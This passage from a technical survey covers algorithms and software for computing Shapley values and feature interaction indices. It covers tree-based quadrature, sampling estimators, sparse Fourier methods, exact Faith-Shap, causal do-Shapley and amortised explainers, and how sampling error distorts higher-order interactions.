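Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, go one step further and work leaf by leaf. They don't compute all components, only the Shapley interaction index for groups of a chosen size. This index is the expected discrete derivative $D_S(p)$, averaged over the probability $p$ that a coin makes each other feature known. For a single leaf, $D_S(p)$ has a simple form:

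$$D_S(p) = R \prod_{i \in S} (q_i - 1) \prod_{j \notin S} \bigl(1 + (q_j - 1)\,p\bigr).$$

Here $R$ is the leaf's contribution when no feature is known, and $q_i$ is the factor by which knowing feature $i$ multiplies it. The second product covers the other features on the path to the leaf. If $S$ contains a feature that isn't on the path, $D_S(p)$ is zero.

Suppose a leaf has the value 1, half of the training rows pass the income split, and a quarter of those pass the loan split. With nothing known, the leaf contributes $R = 1/8$. For an applicant who passes both splits, knowing the income doubles this contribution and knowing the loan quadruples it, so the interaction is $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 \times 3 = 3/8$. For income alone, $D(p) = \tfrac{1}{8}(1 + 3p)$. Averaging this over $p$ gives income's Shapley value, 0.3125.

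Because $D_S(p)$ is a polynomial, Gauss-Legendre quadrature can compute its integral exactly from its values at a few points. For a path with ten features, five points are enough for Shapley values and four for three-way interactions, because each feature in $S$ lowers the degree by one. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, which is exact for paths with up to 16 features. On deeper trees, they find that the remaining error is smaller than the computer's rounding error. The same points could in principle also work for the top-order groups of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which average the same polynomial with different weights on $p$, though they don't try this in the paper.

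On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images with 784 pixels as features, the new algorithm took 13 seconds to compute the pair interactions of 100 images for a model with 10,000 trees. The older TreeSHAP algorithm failed to finish within ten minutes. For a model of forest cover with 54 features, the new algorithm was 12 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ, an earlier algorithm for interactions of any order, at order 2 and about 1,200 times as fast at order 6. Large ensembles of deep trees remain slow at higher orders. For 1,000 deep trees on only eight features, neither algorithm finished computing the three-way interactions of a single row in ten minutes.

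A more serious limitation is how the method removes features. It is neither marginal nor conditional. When a feature is missing, the algorithm follows both branches of a split and weights them by the share of training rows that took each branch. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this path-dependent removal can explain two equivalent trees differently. The AND function from earlier, with two traits that each apply to half of the applicants and have a correlation of 0.6, shows how far apart the explanations can be. For an applicant with both traits:

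| Removal | Income known | Loan known | Shapley value, income | Shapley value, loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on loan first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both trees compute the same function, but whichever feature comes first in the tree gets three times the credit. The value function is subset-compliant, so it defines a decomposition, but that decomposition depends on how the tree is written. I would not use it to decide which of two correlated features matters more.

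### Sampling sets of features

For a model we can only run, without access to its structure, the usual approach is to evaluate some of the sets and estimate the rest. Earlier estimators drew random orders of arrival and needed many model runs to update every group once. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues rearranged the formula so that each run updates every group. If an index weights the discrete derivative of $S$ at a set of size $t$ by $m(t)$, then writing out the derivatives gives

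$$I(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S| - |S \cap T|}\; m\bigl(|T| - |S \cap T|\bigr)\, v(T).$$

The sum runs over all sets $T$, whatever $S$ is. In the first three-player game, $v(\{3\}) = 4$ has weight 1/2 in the Shapley interaction index of players 1 and 2, and weight −1/2 in the indices of the other two pairs, so it adds 2 to the first index and subtracts 2 from each of the others.

SHAP-IQ evaluates all very small and very large sets, as far as the budget allows. It then draws medium-sized sets at random and divides each one's contribution by the probability of drawing it. The estimates are unbiased for any index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms. The typical error halves when the number of samples quadruples. Estimated n-Shapley and Shapley-Taylor values also add up to the correct total. For Faith-Shap, the method covers only groups of the largest size, because the values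 for smaller groups have no convenient formula in terms of discrete derivatives.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on film reviews of 14 words, images cut into 14 patches, and artificial games with 30 features. It clearly beat sampling by random orders. For Faith-Shap, regression did better on the film reviews and SHAP-IQ did better on the artificial games. Surprisingly, charts of n-Shapley values were more accurate when they left out the random part and kept only the sets that SHAP-IQ evaluates exactly, apparently because the random part added more noise than information.

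A formula in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) shows where the noise comes from. If $w(T)$ is the weight of $v(T)$ in the index, $P(T)$ the probability of drawing $T$, and $K$ the number of draws, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{T} \frac{w(T)^2\, v(T)^2}{P(T)} - I(S)^2\right).$$

The noise in the estimates depends on the size of $v(T)$, even if $v$ is easy to predict. In a model without interactions, every pair has a true interaction index of zero, but large main effects still make the estimates noisy.

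This suggests subtracting the predictable part first. One fits a simple proxy model to the sampled values of $v$, computes the proxy's indices exactly, and uses sampling only for the difference between $v$ and the proxy. If the differences are a tenth as large as $v$, the variance falls to a hundredth of its original value. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to causal inference, uses an estimator of this kind and compares it with pure sampling and pure regression. All three recover the exact Shapley values once the budget covers every set, so a poor proxy reduces accuracy at small budgets but doesn't bias the final answer.

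Other recent estimators use interactions only to improve single-feature values. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the Faith-Shap regression to any chosen list of interactions, then computes the Shapley values from the fitted polynomial. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) chooses the list automatically by fitting boosted trees to the sampled sets and keeping the most important interactions. It also relies on the fact that Shapley values depend only on the differences between $v(S)$ and $v$ of the features outside $S$. For example, the sum and the product have the same Shapley values at the input $(2,2)$, because in both models $v(\{1\})$ equals $v(\{2\})$ and $v$ is 4 higher for the full set than for the empty one. The pair interaction that distinguishes the two models lies entirely in the part of $v$ that such an estimator can ignore. Someone who wants interactions therefore can't simply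 reuse the fastest estimator for Shapley values.

### Hundreds of features

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and an estimator that keeps a running value for every group becomes impractical beyond pairs. *SPEX* (2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It represents $v$ as a weighted sum of functions, each equal to +1 on sets containing an even number of features from some group and −1 on all others. This is a Fourier transform for sets, and a sparse version of it finds the few large coefficients without going through all groups. The usual indices and the components can then be computed from the fitted function.

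Searching directly for large components is less robust to noise than searching for large Fourier coefficients. A component of size $k$ is a signed sum of $2^k$ values of $v$. If the errors in these values are independent, the component's error is $2^{k/2}$ times as large as the error in a single value, or about 11 times for seven features. A Fourier coefficient is an average over sets, so small errors in $v$ cause only small errors in the coefficient.

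According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX reaches about 1,000 features, whereas an earlier framework for several interaction indices stops at around 20. SPEX reaches that scale by assuming that only a short list of interactions matters. This assumption fails for a majority vote among many features, where all groups of the same size have the same coefficient by symmetry. I expect text to fit the assumption better, since a word such as "not" interacts mainly with a few words near it, but that depends on the model.

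### Exact Faith-Shap from a full table

Kim and Lee take the opposite approach with TT-FSI, which starts from the full table of $2^d$ values and speeds up the computation of exact Faith-Shap values. It first computes the components by subtraction, as in the table at the start. It then adds the correction term, in which every large component contributes to every small group inside it.

Written as a matrix, that step has $2^d$ rows and $2^d$ columns, or 4.3 billion entries for 16 features. But the weight of a component depends only on the sizes of the small group and the large one, so the algorithm can go through the features one at a time and count how many so far belong to each group. After $k$ features there are at most $(n+1)(k+1)$ combinations of counts, where $n$ is the explanation order. The rules for updating the counts form the "tensor train" in the method's name, and they replace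 the matrix while using very little memory.

At order 3, Kim and Lee report these running times:

| Features | TT-FSI | Exact mode of the shapiq package | Direct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 ms | 2.5 ms | 22 ms |
| 14 | 25 ms | 2.0 s | 6.9 s |
| 16 | 156 ms | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| 20 | 7.95 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |

The new method's number of operations grows as $n^2d^3 2^d$, compared with $d^n 2^d$ for the direct formula, so it grows no more slowly at orders 2 and 3, the ones people are likely to read. Kim and Lee attribute its measured advantage there to constant-factor improvements in the tensor-train structure. The time of over an hour for 16 features, in the last column, is hard to believe, because even growth as $4^d$ would only raise the time from 7 seconds at 14 features to about two minutes. The memory saving is more convincing, at 21 megabytes instead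 of 4.1 gigabytes for 14 features.

Kim and Lee add that TT-FSI is faster than sampling. With 14 features this is unsurprising, because there are only 16,384 sets and the samplers evaluated up to 10,000 of them. The reported times depend on the number of features and the order but not on the model, so they presumably exclude the time needed to fill the table. Kim and Lee averaged over 100 rows for each set, which for 20 features means 105 million model outputs per explained prediction. They put the practical limit at about 25 features.

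### When a causal graph makes sets redundant

Sometimes many entries of the table are equal for a reason we know in advance. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

the expected outcome $Y$ if someone set the features in $S$ to their values by intervention. Suppose schooling affects default only through income. Once someone has fixed a person's income, fixing their schooling as well changes nothing, so $v(\{\text{income}, \text{schooling}\}) = v(\{\text{income}\})$.

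The algorithm takes the causal graph as input and sorts all feature sets into classes whose members must have the same value of $v$. It starts from the full set and removes one feature at a time, choosing only features that still have an open path to the outcome, so it never lists all $2^d$ sets. Then it evaluates $v$ once per class. The number of classes ranges from about $d$, when the features form a chain, to $2^d$. In causal graphs learned from 156 real datasets, it was often far below $2^d$.

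The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values come at little extra cost. Their weights depend only on the sizes of the sets and their overlaps, so one can add up the weights for a whole class at once. In the schooling example, the formula for the pair component reduces to

$$f_{12} = v(\emptyset) - v(\{\text{schooling}\}),$$

which is minus the main effect of schooling. This interaction has nothing to do with income changing the effect of schooling. It cancels an effect that would otherwise count twice, as the interaction under conditional removal did in the lender's model.

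The shortcut needs a correct causal graph, and it explains a real-world outcome, not a trained model's output. If we treated the model's prediction as the outcome, with an arrow directly to it from every feature, no feature would block another and every set of features would be its own class. Witter and colleagues also measure accuracy only for single-feature values.

### Training a model that gives its own Shapley values

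All of these methods have to start again for every new prediction, or at least evaluate the new input. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, instead trains a neural network that takes an input $x$ and returns $d$ numbers $\phi_i(x)$. Each training step draws a random input and a random set $S$, with the probabilities from the Shapley regression, and adjusts the network so that the numbers for the features in $S$ add up to $v(S)$. After training, a single pass through the network gives approximate Shapley values for any input.

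Enouen and Liu train an additive model in the same way in their method InstaSHAP. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_X\, \mathbb{E}_S \Bigl[\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le n} g_T(X_T)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where each $g_T$ sees only the features in $T$ and counts only if $S$ contains all of them. In FastSHAP, by contrast, each number may depend on the whole input.

The masking also determines which decomposition the model learns. Ordinary training constrains only the sum of all terms, so it can't distinguish $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ from $-x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2)$. Masked training requires that, for every set $S$, the terms whose features all belong to $S$ add up to $v(S)$, which determines the components. If the model has enough terms to satisfy this requirement, its terms are the components. Dividing each one equally among its features then gives the Shapley values.

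The number of terms needed depends on $v$ as well as on the model. Enouen and Liu use conditional removal, which requires an interaction term even for the lender's score $f(x) = x_1$. With a correlation of 0.6, a masked model that has no interactions and must match the full prediction can only learn $g_1 = x_1$ and $g_2 = 0$. It gives schooling a Shapley value of 0, although the correct value under conditional removal is $0.3x_2$. With a pair term, the model can learn $g_1 = x_1$, $g_2 = 0.6x_2$ and $g_{12} = -0.6x_2$, which gives the correct Shapley value.

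On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP throughout training. The test suits InstaSHAP because the functions were built as low-order additive models. For the bird photographs, where the additive models were far less accurate than the neural network, FastSHAP can in principle represent Shapley values that InstaSHAP can't. But FastSHAP returns no interactions, though Enouen and Liu note that one could train it to return Faith-Shap values, with one output for each group of up to $n$ features.

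Both methods are worthwhile only for explaining many predictions from the same model, and retraining that model means starting over. Under conditional removal, one also has to estimate the targets $v(S)$ before training on them.

### An exact calculation from inexact averages

An algorithm can compute components exactly from its table and still get them wrong, because the table contains averages over a finite sample. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that researchers have paid much less attention to this source of error than to computing time.

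They tested it on a function whose components they knew. The function divides the range of each of $k$ features into equal intervals and alternates between 0 and 1 from cell to cell, like a chessboard. Other features have no effect. If the features are independent and uniformly distributed, averaging over any one of the $k$ features gives 1/2. So $v(S)$ is 1/2 unless $S$ contains all $k$ features, and the only component besides the constant is a $k$-way interaction of 1/2 or −1/2.

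Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the components with ten features and between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each $v(S)$. With few samples, the results contained lower-order effects that don't exist. For the three-way interaction, they disappeared as the number of samples increased. For the seven-way interaction, the estimates reliably showed that the interaction existed, but the estimate of its size remained imprecise with any reasonable number of samples.

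A rough calculation explains the difference. Each average is the share of heads in $N$ tosses of a fair coin, so its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. A group of $s$ features combines $2^s$ such averages, and there are many groups. If one uses the same sample for every set, the absolute values of the false effects add up to about:

| Samples | Three-way interaction | Seven-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
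| 100 | 0.41 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.19 |

The true effect is 0.5 in each case. With seven features, even a million samples leave false effects across 126 smaller groups of features, and these add up to more than a third of the true effect.

The chessboard is an extreme case, but they also checked a real model. For the nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting times, they estimated $v(S)$ from 500, 5,000 and all 133,549 rows. With 500 rows, the chart of one prediction showed false interactions of orders 4 and 5. With 5,000 rows, it looked almost the same as with all of them. Main effects were already accurate with 500 rows, but many of the small higher-order terms were still imprecise with 5,000. The chart is more reliable than the individual terms because it adds up many of them and their errors partly cancel. Estimating a particular five-way interaction therefore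 takes more data than estimating roughly how much five-way interaction there is.

The values that Kim and Lee call exact are exact for the 100 rows they average over. TT-FSI agrees with the direct formula to about 14 decimal places, but both start from those averages, and an average of a yes/no output over 100 rows can easily be off by 0.05. Averaging is easier with tree algorithms, which can count how many training rows fall on each side of a split instead of running the model on each row.

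### Software and the largest problems so far

| Software or method | Output | Largest number of features reported | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| glex (R) | All components under marginal removal | None stated | XGBoost or random planted forests with shallow trees |
| XGBoost, shap | Shapley values and pair interactions | 784 | Tree models, path-dependent removal |
| nshap (Python) | n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap | 10 | Evaluates every set |
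| shapiq (Python) | Most interaction indices, exact or sampled | 16 for trained models, 30 for artificial games | Sampling error |
| TT-FSI | Exact Faith-Shap | 20 | Needs every $v(S)$ |
| SPEX | Indices and components of a fitted function | About 1,000 | Few large interactions |

The random planted forest in the first row is a tree ensemble that Hiabu and co-workers designed as a sum of low-dimensional functions. The figures for nshap and shapiq come from experiments in papers by Bordt and von Luxburg and by Fumagalli and colleagues, so the packages may handle more today. XGBoost has adopted the CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP for the release after 3.2.0, and the widely used shap package calls XGBoost's code for XGBoost models. Many people will therefore get faster pair interactions without changing their programs. Those interactions will use path-dependent removal, which people may not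 know they have chosen.
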